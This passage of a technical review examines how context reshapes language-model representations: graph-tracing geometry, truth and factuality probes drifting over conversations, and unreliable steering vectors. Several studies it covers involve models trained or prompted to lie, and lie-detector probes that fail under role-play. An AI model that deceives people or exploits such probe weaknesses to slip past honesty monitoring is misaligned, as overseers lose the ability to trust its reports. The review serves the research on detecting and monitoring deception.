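$$\text{apple}=(1,\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12),\quad \text{bird}=(\tfrac12,1,\tfrac12,0),\quad \text{sand}=(0,\tfrac12,1,\tfrac12),\quad \text{math}=(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12,1).$$

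The squared distance is now 1 between neighbours and still 2 between opposite words. The four vectors form a square in ring order, with a normalized energy of 0.50 and a distance correlation of 1. This happened without any search for the ring's structure. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a single round of mixing produced a clear grid.

In this toy model, the square exists only in the averages. An instance of "bird" that follows "apple" has the vector (1,1,0,0), and one that follows "sand" has (0,1,1,0). Neither vector contains information about both neighbours. Arditi found a similar pattern in Llama, where instances of "math" that followed "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane". So part of the apparent reorganization may come from the researchers' averaging over instances rather than from the model itself.

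Arditi acknowledges gaps in the mixing explanation. A real attention head transforms a vector before adding it, so it can't simply add the previous word. Previous-token heads are also active from the beginning of the text, whereas the grid appears only after many words. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a theory that may help with the second problem. It proves, in a simplified framework, that hidden states converge both as the context grows and from layer to layer, which favours representations that vary smoothly over the graph. The theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero.

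Ransome tested whether the grid affects the model's predictions or is only a by-product in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026). Removing the three dimensions that best captured the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7%. Removing the grid dimensions also lowered accuracy further after the top copying heads had been removed. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute to performance.

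However, the control is weak because three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the variation between the words, while the grid dimensions contain a lot. Removing the grid dimensions could make the words harder to tell apart, which would also impair copying.

### Two graphs in one context

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate inference from copying by mixing two graphs in the same lists. Llama-3.1-8B was given lists made of 100-token segments, each a walk on either a 16-word grid or a 16-word ring. A mixture ratio set the probability that a segment came from the ring.

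When both graphs used the same words and contributed equally, plots of the averaged hidden states showed the grid in one pair of dimensions and the ring in another. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying local transitions would have produced a single blend. But a blend can contain both patterns, because if the two arrangements of words are unrelated, mixing each word with its neighbours from both graphs would tend to leave traces of the grid and the ring in different dimensions.

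Their energy measurements don't support a growing resemblance to the graph either. Normalized energy should fall as neighbours become more alike, but in a test with the ring it rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with 1,400 tokens. The plots are the main evidence that the structure became clearer.

They also report that the grid needed more context than the ring, and attribute this to a bias towards simpler structures. Copying could also explain the difference, because the grid has 24 links and the ring has 16, and it takes more context to show them all.

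Their interventions test more directly whether the model uses these representations. In the first, they ran the model on a grid text and a ring text that ended in the same word, then replaced the ring text's final hidden state with the grid text's. They scored the result from 0 (the model still prefers ring neighbours as much as before the replacement) to 1 (it prefers grid neighbours as much as it does after the grid text). The score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

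High scores are expected in late layers, where the final hidden state largely determines the prediction, however the model arrived at it. To rule out copying, Kowalyshyn and colleagues looked separately at grid neighbours that had never occurred next to the final word in the ring text. The replacement also favoured these from layer 26 onwards. But the inserted hidden state came from the grid text, where the model had probably seen those pairs many times and could have copied them.

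In the second intervention, they steered the model with a single vector, the average hidden state in grid texts minus the average in ring texts. Adding five times this vector to the final hidden state of new ring texts moved the preference 0.449 of the way towards the grid. Random vectors of the same length moved it 0.019, and a vector calculated from shuffled labels had almost no effect. This is better evidence that the model represents which kind of graph the text follows, since one vector worked for many final words. Some of the effect could still reflect word frequency, because words in the middle of a grid have more neighbours and so occur more often. The vector also had little effect on specific links that the ring text didn't contain.

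Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate together. A task that exact copying can't solve provides better support for that view. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden grid in which every position has four related words, such as four animals or four foods. Each time the walk reaches a position, the list shows one of its words at random.

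The context omitted some pairs of words whose positions were neighbours. Gemma-2-27B still gave words from neighbouring positions higher scores than other words, though the gap was smaller than for pairs that appeared in the context. The model must therefore have generalised beyond exact pairs, but it may not have needed a map of the grid to do so. The four words at each position had similar meanings, so copying what followed a similar word would also work.

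### Using the graph for another task

A model that has a map of a graph should be able to use it for more than predicting the next step. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* in a given context if it is present in the hidden states but does not affect the model's response. They tested four open models (OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3) on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

Their first test changed only the format of the graph-tracing task. The models reliably continued the list with a valid word when it appeared at the start of their own response, but performed poorly when it appeared in a user's message that asked for the next word. The hidden states reflected the graph equally well in both formats. Induction heads may explain the difference. They look up what followed the current word earlier in the text, but in the second format a few formatting tokens separate the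 list from the answer, so the current token is no longer a word from the list.

The second test, *adaptive world modeling*, required the model to use the graph for a new purpose. The prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it on the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. Exact copying fails because the two words are never adjacent in the walk.

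The open models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid, for both one-step and two-step rules. This is only a little above the 33% that a model could score by guessing. For the one-step rule, it could pick a random neighbour from the walk. For the two-step rule, the six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so it could guess among the remaining three without any knowledge of the grid.

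When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored over 75%, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues also found that the grid was less clear in the hidden states of words when they appeared in the examples than when the same words appeared in the walk, so the new structure had not fully carried over to the part of the text where the task required it.

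They then tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. These did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy dropped sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored near 100% when given the coordinates. More capable models have since appeared, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

Demonstrations can improve a model's accuracy on the two-step rule. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32 demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, examples and answer. The words had different positions in every demonstration, so the model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier one. Accuracy rose in all nine models tested, and it also rose when the demonstrations used graphs of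 a different shape.

In the main experiments, on three Qwen3 models, the demonstrations didn't make the graph any clearer. A linear probe could identify neighbouring words about equally well with and without them, and normalized energy hardly changed. What changed was where the hidden states represented the graph. Probes trained with demonstrations failed on hidden states from prompts without them, and the average hidden state had shifted almost at right angles to the dimensions that encoded the graph. (This shift differs from a task vector, which summarises what a set of examples asks the model to do.)

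Matsutani and colleagues tested whether the models used the graph by repeatedly erasing the dimensions from which a probe could read it. As a control, stronger than Ransome's, they removed equally large components in random directions. Erasing the graph reduced the probability of the correct answer more than random removal did, and the difference was larger with demonstrations.

The improvement in accuracy has another source. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, accuracy with demonstrations was nearly as high as without shuffling. They attribute this to elimination, and the count of remaining words above shows how much elimination can raise accuracy. The demonstrations probably teach the models to rule out used words as well as to draw on the graph.

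### What a geometric pattern is evidence of

In two of these experiments, performance changed while the geometry stayed roughly the same. Removing induction heads cut accuracy by more than half but left the grid in place. Adding demonstrations raised accuracy on the two-step rule, but the graph was about as easy to read from the hidden states as before. The same pattern can therefore be present whether the model uses the information in it well or poorly.

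A grid in a plot of averaged hidden states shows that they contain information about which words are neighbours. This information came from the context, since the words' positions were random. The grid doesn't show that any single hidden state contains the whole graph, because mixing and averaging could produce the same picture. It also doesn't show whether the model inferred a structure or copied transitions. To distinguish inference from copying, researchers need tasks that copying and elimination can't solve, and interventions that remove the graph but preserve the words' identities.

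## Do directions for concepts such as truth keep their meaning during a conversation?

A conversation may change what a direction represents, much as the context in graph tracing rearranged a model's vectors for familiar words. Researchers often fit a direction on short prompts, label it "factuality" or "honesty", and use it to monitor or steer a model elsewhere. This works only if true statements stay on the same side of the direction in the new context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by following a factuality direction through several conversations with Gemma 3 27B.

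### Fitting a factuality direction

Lampinen and colleagues started with yes/no questions that have clear answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They balanced the questions so that "Yes" was correct about as often as "No". Otherwise a probe could score well just by detecting the word "Yes".

The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and took the hidden state at the answer token. Because they supplied the answers, Gemma processed each one as if it had already given that answer, and they could compare its representations of the true and the false answer.

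A logistic regression was then trained on 90% of the questions to predict whether an answer was factual, and tested on the rest. It gives answer $a$ to question $q$ the score $\phi(q,a)=w\cdot h(q,a)+b$, where a positive score means "factual" and the vector $w$ is the factuality direction.

The *margin score* summarises how well the direction separates true answers from false ones. If $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the other one, then

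$$\mathrm{margin}=\sum_i\bigl[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\bigr].$$

Here is an example with two questions and invented scores. ("Qualia" are subjective experiences.)

| | "Are you a large language model?" | "Do you experience qualia?" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | Yes | No | |
| Scores before a conversation | Yes 3, No −2 | No 2, Yes −1 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Scores after it | Yes 3, No −2 | No −2, Yes 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

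The sign for the second question has flipped, but the total is still positive. This is a good reason to calculate the margin separately for generic questions and for questions on the topic of the conversation, as Lampinen and colleagues did. The margin also doesn't change when a shift affects both answers to a question equally.

### Opposite day

The first test was a short prompt in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example model answers follow, that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. In the hidden states, false answers now scored higher than true ones on the factuality direction. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way, and Qwen3 14B gave similar but noisier results.

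This doesn't mean that Gemma's representation of the facts had reversed. In an ordinary prompt, the factual answer is also the one the model should give, so a probe trained only on ordinary prompts could be detecting either property. Opposite day separates them:

| Prompt and answer | Factual? | Called for by the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, true answer | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary prompt, false answer | No | No |
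| Opposite day, true answer | Yes | No |
| Opposite day, false answer | No | Yes |

Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained their later probes on both kinds of prompt and always labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. A probe that detects whether an answer is the one the prompt calls for would fail on half of this training data.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls it *perfect aliasing* when two labels always agree, and shows how misleading this can be. In the experiment, the prompt gives a model a secret bit (0 or 1), which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then tested probes on its hidden states and measured their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation,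 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means a complete reversal.

On conversations with rivals, a truth probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer, while a probe trained on both had an AUROC of 1.000. Because the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, the first probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. A reversed truth score therefore doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth. But the second probe had about twice as much training data, and it may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

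### Which questions change sides

The main experiment used two conversations. One was part of a published dialogue about a model's consciousness. In the other, a role-play about chakras, the model ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither. The researchers replayed the scripts as if Gemma had written the model's side, then asked it questions:

| Gemma's accuracy on questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
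|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The hidden states followed much the same pattern. The margin stayed positive for generic questions, but in both conversations it became negative for questions on the topic, even though the probe had been trained to be robust to opposite day.

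The chakras result is clearer than the consciousness result. Whether a model has experiences is disputed, so scoring "No" as the factual answer is partly a choice. The set of consciousness questions may also be small, since its percentages are consistent with as few as 22 questions.

Results were similar in a live conversation, where Gemma wrote its own replies and the user's side of the consciousness dialogue was repeated with slight changes to fit them. The questions about consciousness again changed sides. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without using labels, had the same problem, and after a long conversation it often failed on generic questions too.

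Representations can also change back. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claims to be conscious and the other denies it. After a few turns, the factuality scores switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. In another test, the researchers ended the chakras conversation with one added exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakras questions moved much of the way back, but not above zero. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly shrank, although accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

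Fiction changed the representations much less when the conversation marked it as fiction. They hardly changed after the model wrote a story, at a user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversations. The changes were also weaker in the smaller, 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of its context.

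Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested few conversations, because each one needs its own questions. They read the hidden states after the answer, so they couldn't check whether these representations influence the model's output. Asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing. They also haven't established the mechanism behind the changes.

### Changed belief, role-play or a mislabelled probe?

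Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the effect as role-play, in which the representations adapt to the part the model is currently playing. The evidence that the conversation changes what the model believes is weak, because replaying someone else's script was enough to produce the effect, the scores reversed repeatedly within one argument, and a single exchange undid much of the change.

Playing a role doesn't always change a truth probe's output. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B as it played 15 historical characters, including Darwin. The test used claims that are false today but that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. Prompts and examples changed what the model said but hardly changed its truth representations. Even fine-tuning on a character's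 answers raised the claims' truth scores by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When challenged, the fine-tuned models defended these claims only 14% of the time.

Training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model misbehave broadly, which is called *emergent misalignment*. This training had a larger effect, raising the truth probe's scores for false statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28 on the same scale. The model also defended its false claims 56% of the time. So a truth probe can detect a deep change in a model, but ordinary role-play didn't produce one here.

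It isn't clear why Lampinen and colleagues found so much more movement. Sturgeon and colleagues placed their statements in the user's turn, but placing them in the model's own turn made no significant difference. Their role-play prompts described a character, whereas the chakras script made it look as if the model had already argued for the claims. The two studies also used different models and types of question.

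A third possibility is that the probe never measured truth, only what the current speaker accepts as true. Opposite-day training can't separate the two, because someone playing opposite day still knows the real answer, so they agree in all four rows of the table above. They differ only when the speaker sincerely holds a false view, as in the chakras conversation. A probe for what the speaker accepts would classify every training example correctly, then reverse on chakras but not on general facts. This would also fit the role-play account, which describes what changes in the model but not what the probe measures.

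### Probes for contexts not used in training

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly whether probes follow a character's beliefs. They prompted three models to play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. For each question, they also collected the truthful answer that the model gives as an ordinary assistant.

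In the first test, most existing probes separated true answers from false ones well. But every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true answer followed the assistant's, so a probe could separate them by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

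They suspected that the probes had learned to detect properties that usually accompany truth, and built tests in which those properties and truth favor different answers. In one test, the model is told to put a sum in square brackets, and the two possible answers are the right number in round brackets and a wrong number in square brackets. On Llama, nearly all the existing probes scored the wrong number higher, which suggests that they detected whether an answer followed instructions. Another test describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may answer either way.

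The paper's own probe was trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and on *forced-opposite questions*, in which the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer but the labels still follow the facts. The table compares it with an older type of probe trained on nearly the same data without the forced-opposite questions. Both answers follow the character's prompt, and none of the characters appeared in training.

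| Model | AUROC without forced-opposite questions | AUROC with them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.668 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.215 | 0.988 |

On Gemma 3 27B, the older type of probe had an AUROC of 0.000 on the test of private beliefs, meaning it always ranked the character's false answer above the truth. The new probe scored 0.999. A truth probe can therefore follow a character's beliefs completely, and better training data can prevent this, at least in a simple case. The new probe still did poorly in some cases, such as a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, for whom its AUROC on the same model was only 0.693.

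Forced-opposite questions resemble the opposite-day examples that did not prevent Lampinen and colleagues' probe from failing, and both studies used Gemma 3 27B. But von Klinski and colleagues tested one-sentence answers after a single prompt, and read the hidden state at the end of the answer. They leave long conversations to future work, so it's unknown whether their probe would stay accurate on the chakras script.

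Training on more varied data helps, but mostly for the kinds of data included. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 when a model changed its answer to agree with the user, or when the prompt asked it to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all these cases together did well on each of them, so some shared direction exists. That result doesn't show how the probe would perform on new kinds of lies, and Ying and colleagues warn that it may still miss them.

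They could predict which probes would transfer by comparing their directions. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary explained 98%. For probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ and test data with covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

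The weighting helps because a probe's direction can include components along which the hidden states barely vary. These components lower the cosine similarity without changing any classification. But the measure needs data from the new context, so it can't show that a probe works in contexts nobody has sampled.

Other work also argues against assuming a universal truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction depends on the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. Its probes' accuracy fell to chance on statements that required counting over a list of more than two items. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which two models worked together on a task, and one model's assertion shifted the other's representation of whether a proposition was true.

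### Directions that turn between layers

Directions can also change within a single pass through a model. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements, with an instruction either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they computed a factuality direction at each layer by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones.

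The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers where they first became clear. They began to separate around layer 9, passed through a right angle and ended up nearly opposite. This pattern held across a wide range of 156 different ways of asking for lies. It also appeared when the model agreed with a user's mistakes, and when it played a salesperson with an incentive to mislead. The same thing happened in a task without any deception, where the direction for left and right turned when the model had to answer from another person's viewpoint.

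Yang and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the instruction. But the same measurements could arise without any direction turning. Suppose that $u$ is a fixed direction for truth and $v$ a fixed direction for the answer the model is about to give, with both of length 1 and at right angles. An honest model answers "True" to true statements and a lying one answers "False", so the two measured directions are

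$$d_{\text{honest}}=pu+qv,\qquad d_{\text{lying}}=pu-qv,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the strengths of the two components. The cosine similarity is

$$\cos(d_{\text{honest}},d_{\text{lying}})=\frac{p^2-q^2}{p^2+q^2}.$$

In an early layer with $p=1$ and $q=0$, the cosine is 1. It falls to 0 when the answer signal becomes as strong as the truth signal, and to −0.6 if the truth signal then fades to $p=0.5$ while $q=1$. The measured direction appears to rotate even though $u$ and $v$ stay fixed. In Jayabahu's experiment, a probe could still recover the true bit at the last layer of a model that was about to lie, which supports this possibility.

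Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the rotation. They copied the average activity of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones, which shifted both the model's answers and the factuality direction. Copying the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that lying and rotation probably share a cause, not that the rotation causes the lying.

Fitting a new direction in each condition can exaggerate how much a representation has changed. Jayabahu gave one model 14 instructions about deceiving rivals. Truth probes refitted for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, whereas a probe fitted once and then frozen stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On another task, where the model had to infer a binary value, the frozen probes did worse, with AUROCs as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting results from both kinds of probe would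 show more clearly whether the representation has changed or only the probe.

Lampinen and colleagues used one probe per layer for all stages of a conversation, so refitting the probes can't explain the flips they found. For questions on the conversation's topic, the flips were already present in the first layers where factuality could be read reliably, so they didn't develop gradually across layers.

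### Why averaged steering vectors are unreliable

If a direction's meaning depends on context, adding it to hidden states may not have the intended effect. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a different direction, fitted to the hidden states just before the answer, that predicts whether the model will say "Yes". Adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no conversation, but less likely after the chakras conversation. The effect did not reverse for consciousness.

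A reversal is possible because the layers after the intervention are non-linear. Let $s(h)$ be the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", given the hidden state $h$. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $v$ changes that preference by about

$$\alpha\,\nabla s(h)\cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla s(h)$ depends on $h$, and therefore on the context. If a change in context makes the gradient point away from $v$, the same intervention has the opposite effect.

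Many steering vectors are averages of differences. Researchers take pairs of prompts, one showing a behaviour and one not, and compute

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(h_i^+-h_i^-\bigr).$$

Like a prototype, this average does not show how much the individual differences vary. If the differences within two pairs are (2,1) and (2,−1), their average is (2,0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are (1,3) and (1,−3), the average is (1,0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the average represents neither pair well.

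Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), covers 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors with different directions but similar overall performance, so changing the prompts didn't fix the unreliability.

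These predictors describe average behaviour and may not predict the effect on a particular input. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, cite evidence that separation doesn't always predict success. They argue that, as in superposition, concepts outnumber dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. A steering vector then also moves the hidden state along other concepts' directions, which can help or block the intended change. In their theory, the vectors can be used to predict the size of this sideways movement but not whether it helps. Two vectors equally close to the ideal direction can therefore have different effects on the same input.

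A direction that works well for reading a concept may also work poorly for steering. When Ying and colleagues added their general truth direction to a smaller Llama model, its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones fell slightly, while most of the directions for specific kinds of truth slightly raised it. In Jayabahu's game, adding the direction that perfectly recovered the true bit made at most 2 in 1,000 of Gemma's lies truthful.

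Even when steering works, the explanation for why it works can be wrong. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied a small Llama model that labelled every conclusion as following from its premise, even "Alice is married to Alice" from "Alice is married to Bob". Yuan and Vlachos averaged the model's hidden states separately for correct and incorrect answers, then steered with the difference between the two averages. When they applied this vector only to contradictions, accuracy on them rose from 0% to 100%.

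They then applied the same vector to valid conclusions, which the model had already classified correctly 99.6% of the time, and accuracy fell to 40.4%. The vector had mostly made the model output "contradiction". This is perfect aliasing again, because "contradiction" was the correct answer in all the cases the model used to get wrong.

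## Can the effect of context be calculated by comparing and subtracting vectors?

Researchers who use an averaged steering vector assume that a change of context moves different hidden states in roughly the same way. If it does, subtracting the overall mean from the average hidden state in each context should isolate the effect of that context. Unlike learned methods such as SAEs, this method requires researchers to decide in advance which instances share a context.

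### Subtracting the means of whole sequences

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied this method to several pretrained models. They sampled about 6,400 sequences of text and split the hidden state at position $t$ of sequence $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\mathrm{pos}_t+\mathrm{ctx}_c+\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the hidden states at one layer. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean at position $t$ over all sequences, minus $\mu$. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the mean over all positions in sequence $c$, minus $\mu$. The remainder is the hidden state minus these three terms. "Context" here means the whole sequence, so every token in a sequence has the same context part. This includes the first token, even though its hidden state in a left-to-right model doesn't depend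 on the later tokens.

The position parts form a smooth curve, often a spiral, that takes up only about 9 to 13 dimensions in the pretrained models. The curve persisted even when Song and Zhong gave the model BLOOM random tokens. By their measure of relative size, position was a large component in GPT-2 (0.84 on web text) and a small one in Llama 2 (0.14), probably because Llama 2 doesn't add position information to its input vectors.

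The context parts cluster by document and topic. In GPT-2, their average cosine similarity was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. The separation was weaker in Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, where the averages were 0.60 within clusters and 0.47 between them.

Position and context parts were also nearly at right angles in GPT-2, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05. Random vectors with the same number of dimensions would average about 0.03, ignoring signs. In Llama 2, the average ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 depending on the text, and varied a lot between layers. Removing the position directions from a hidden state would therefore leave the context part almost intact in GPT-2, but not always in Llama 2.

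The context part imperfectly measures what context does to a token. At the input layer, context has had no effect yet, but $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average of the static vectors of the words in the sequence, not zero. Texts on one topic could therefore cluster just because they use the same words. The formula also has no term for the token's identity, so the remainder mixes the word's own contribution with any effect that context has on that word in particular. Separating these requires comparing the same words in different contexts.

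### Two words in two contexts

If every word $w$ on a list appears in every context $c$, the split becomes

$$h(w,c)=\mu+\mathrm{word}_w+\mathrm{ctx}_c+\mathrm{int}_{w,c}.$$

The word part is the word's average over the contexts minus $\mu$, and the context part is the context's average over the words minus $\mu$. The last term is the *interaction*, which depends on the combination of word and context. Statisticians call this a two-way analysis of variance. The variances of the three parts add up to the total variance, just as the variances between and within words do when we average over instances.

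Suppose first that each hidden state is a single number:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Word B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The word parts are −2 and 2, and the context parts are −1 and 1. Adding the matching word and context parts to the overall mean reproduces every value (for example, 4 − 2 − 1 = 1), so there is no interaction. Switching from context 1 to context 2 adds 2 to both words, and subtracting the context part removes the effect of context from both.

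Now take different values:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Word B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every mean is 3, so the word and context parts are all zero and all the variance comes from their interaction. Switching from context 1 to context 2 lowers A by 4 and raises B by 4. The average change is therefore zero, and subtracting the means shows no effect, although context changes every value in the table. A steering vector calculated from these four values would also be zero. Even a linear probe given both the value and the word's identity would fail to identify the context, because 5 indicates context 1 for A and context 2 for B. A separate probe for each word would identify it correctly every time.

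The toy model of attention lies between these extremes. In it, "river" shifts "bank" by (−0.5, 0.5) and "mud" by (0, 0.73), an average shift of (−0.25, 0.62). Subtracting this average from "bank" beside "river" gives (1.75, 1.88) instead of the correct (2, 2). Interaction between word and context accounts for about 15% of the variance that context causes in these four vectors.

Ordinary text rarely provides examples for every cell of such a table. "Deposit" is more common in financial texts than in recipes, so the average for a financial context partly reflects which words occur there. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by putting all their words into the same sentence templates. Researchers who use natural text have to control for the words another way.

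### Task and token in small Transformers

In Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, the contexts are simple enough to measure the interaction directly. The researchers trained small Transformers from scratch on sequences that each followed one of three hidden rules, or *tasks*. The model had to infer the task from the sequence, so the task is the state that the context puts it in. There were three main experiments:

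- **Dice.** Each task is a biased die with its own odds, and the tokens are successive rolls.
- **Markov chains.** Each task is a table of odds for the next token, given the current one.
- **Linear regression.** The sequence alternates between inputs and outputs, and each task has its own weights for calculating an output from an input.

A *task vector* is the average hidden state for one task after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. It is therefore the context part under another name. Yan and colleagues asked how much of the variance in hidden states the task and the current token explain together, and how much of the explained variance is interaction. These are the results at the last position they measured:

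| Experiment | Variance left unexplained, across layers | Interaction, first layer shown | Interaction, last layer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.4–2.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | 0.5–7.1% | under 0.1% | 51.2% |
| Linear regression | 4.0–8.4% | under 0.1% | 11.7% |

Task and token account for more than 91% of the variance in every case. They explain less near the start of a sequence, when there is little evidence about the task, and generally explain more in later layers.

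In the Markov-chain model, the two parts add less simply in later layers. The interaction between them made up 1.9% of the explained variance at the third layer, 12.5% at the fourth, 42.0% at the fifth and 51.2% at the last. Task vectors therefore summarize the context's effect well in the middle of this model but poorly near its output.

Yan and colleagues found that the late interaction is closely tied to the model's predictions. A linear formula based on the task, the token and the model's output scores explained 92 to 97% of the variance at every layer. They conclude that the hidden states contain components for computing the next token, and that the late interaction is not genuinely between task and token.

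But a prediction can itself be an interaction. Take two Markov chains over the tokens A and B, one that repeats the current token 90% of the time and one that switches 90% of the time. The probability that A comes next looks like this:

| Current token | Repeating chain | Switching chain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This is the pattern in the second table of words and contexts, where all the means are equal. To represent its prediction in this case, a model has to represent the combination of task and token. The output scores show what the interaction encodes, but they don't make it additive.

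The same reasoning explains why the experiments' results differ. The odds of a die don't depend on the last roll, so predicting them involves no interaction, and its measured share never exceeded 1.3%. In linear regression, the prediction multiplies the task's weights by the current input, and interaction grew towards the output. Next-word prediction in real text usually depends on both the current word and the wider context, so subtracting means probably works poorly in the late layers of language models.

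### Partial evidence and unfamiliar tasks

A context may also put a model only partly into a state. Suppose a model is given rolls of a die that is equally likely to be fair or loaded to land on six half of the time. After one six, the probability that the die is loaded is 0.75, and after two it is 0.9. With only these two tasks, the centred task vectors are $\theta$ for the loaded die and $-\theta$ for the fair one. If the model weights them by these probabilities, the task part of its hidden state is $0.75\theta-0.25\theta=0.5\theta$ after one six and $0.8\theta$ after two. Subtracting the full $\theta$ would remove too much in both cases.

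The small models' hidden states were close to weighted averages of the task vectors, except early in the sequence and in late layers, and the weights closely followed the correct probabilities. To test whether the models use this representation, Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the hidden states with random mixtures of the task vectors and calculated what each mixture should predict. In the Markov-chain model, the gap between the actual and intended predictions (measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match) fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Substituting random vectors of the same length left the gap at 0.22.

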